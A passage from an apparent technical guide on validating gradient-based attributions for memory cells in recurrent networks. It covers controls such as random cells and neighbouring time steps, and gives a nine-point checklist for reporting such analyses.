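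Comparing attributions for neighbouring target steps provides a similar check. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that gradient-based methods tended to favour the current step and neglect earlier ones. If the target is a slowly changing memory cell, the attributions to old inputs should change little from one day to the next. A sudden change needs an explanation, such as a gate that closed that day.

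One control is to compute the same attributions for randomly chosen cells, or for all nine other cells in a ten-cell network, and check whether they show the same pattern. The 2019 study of the snow cell did not include this control. When the target is a direction, random weighted sums of cells can serve as the control.

### What a trustworthy report states

For an engine forecast, Nguyen and colleagues ask for the network's accuracy, a deletion curve and the agreement between training runs. A report on a memory cell needs more:

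1. The network's accuracy on data it wasn't trained on.
2. The exact target, including the layer, the unit, the time step and whether it is a cell state, a hidden state or a gate, along with how many units the researchers examined before choosing it.
3. The baseline sequence and the reason for it, the target's value on both sequences, and the treatment of initial states and static inputs.
4. The integration rule, the number of points, the completeness gap, and how much individual attributions change when the number of points doubles.
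5. The forget gates on both sequences, and whether the gates varied along the path or stayed fixed.
6. How many sequences the researchers explained, how they selected them, and how they combined features, days and signs.
7. Deletion results for the target itself, with the replacement values, a random ranking and a ranking by input size.
8. Results for other training runs, scrambled weights and randomly chosen units.
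9. The result that would have counted against the interpretation, written down before running the tests, and any checks that failed.
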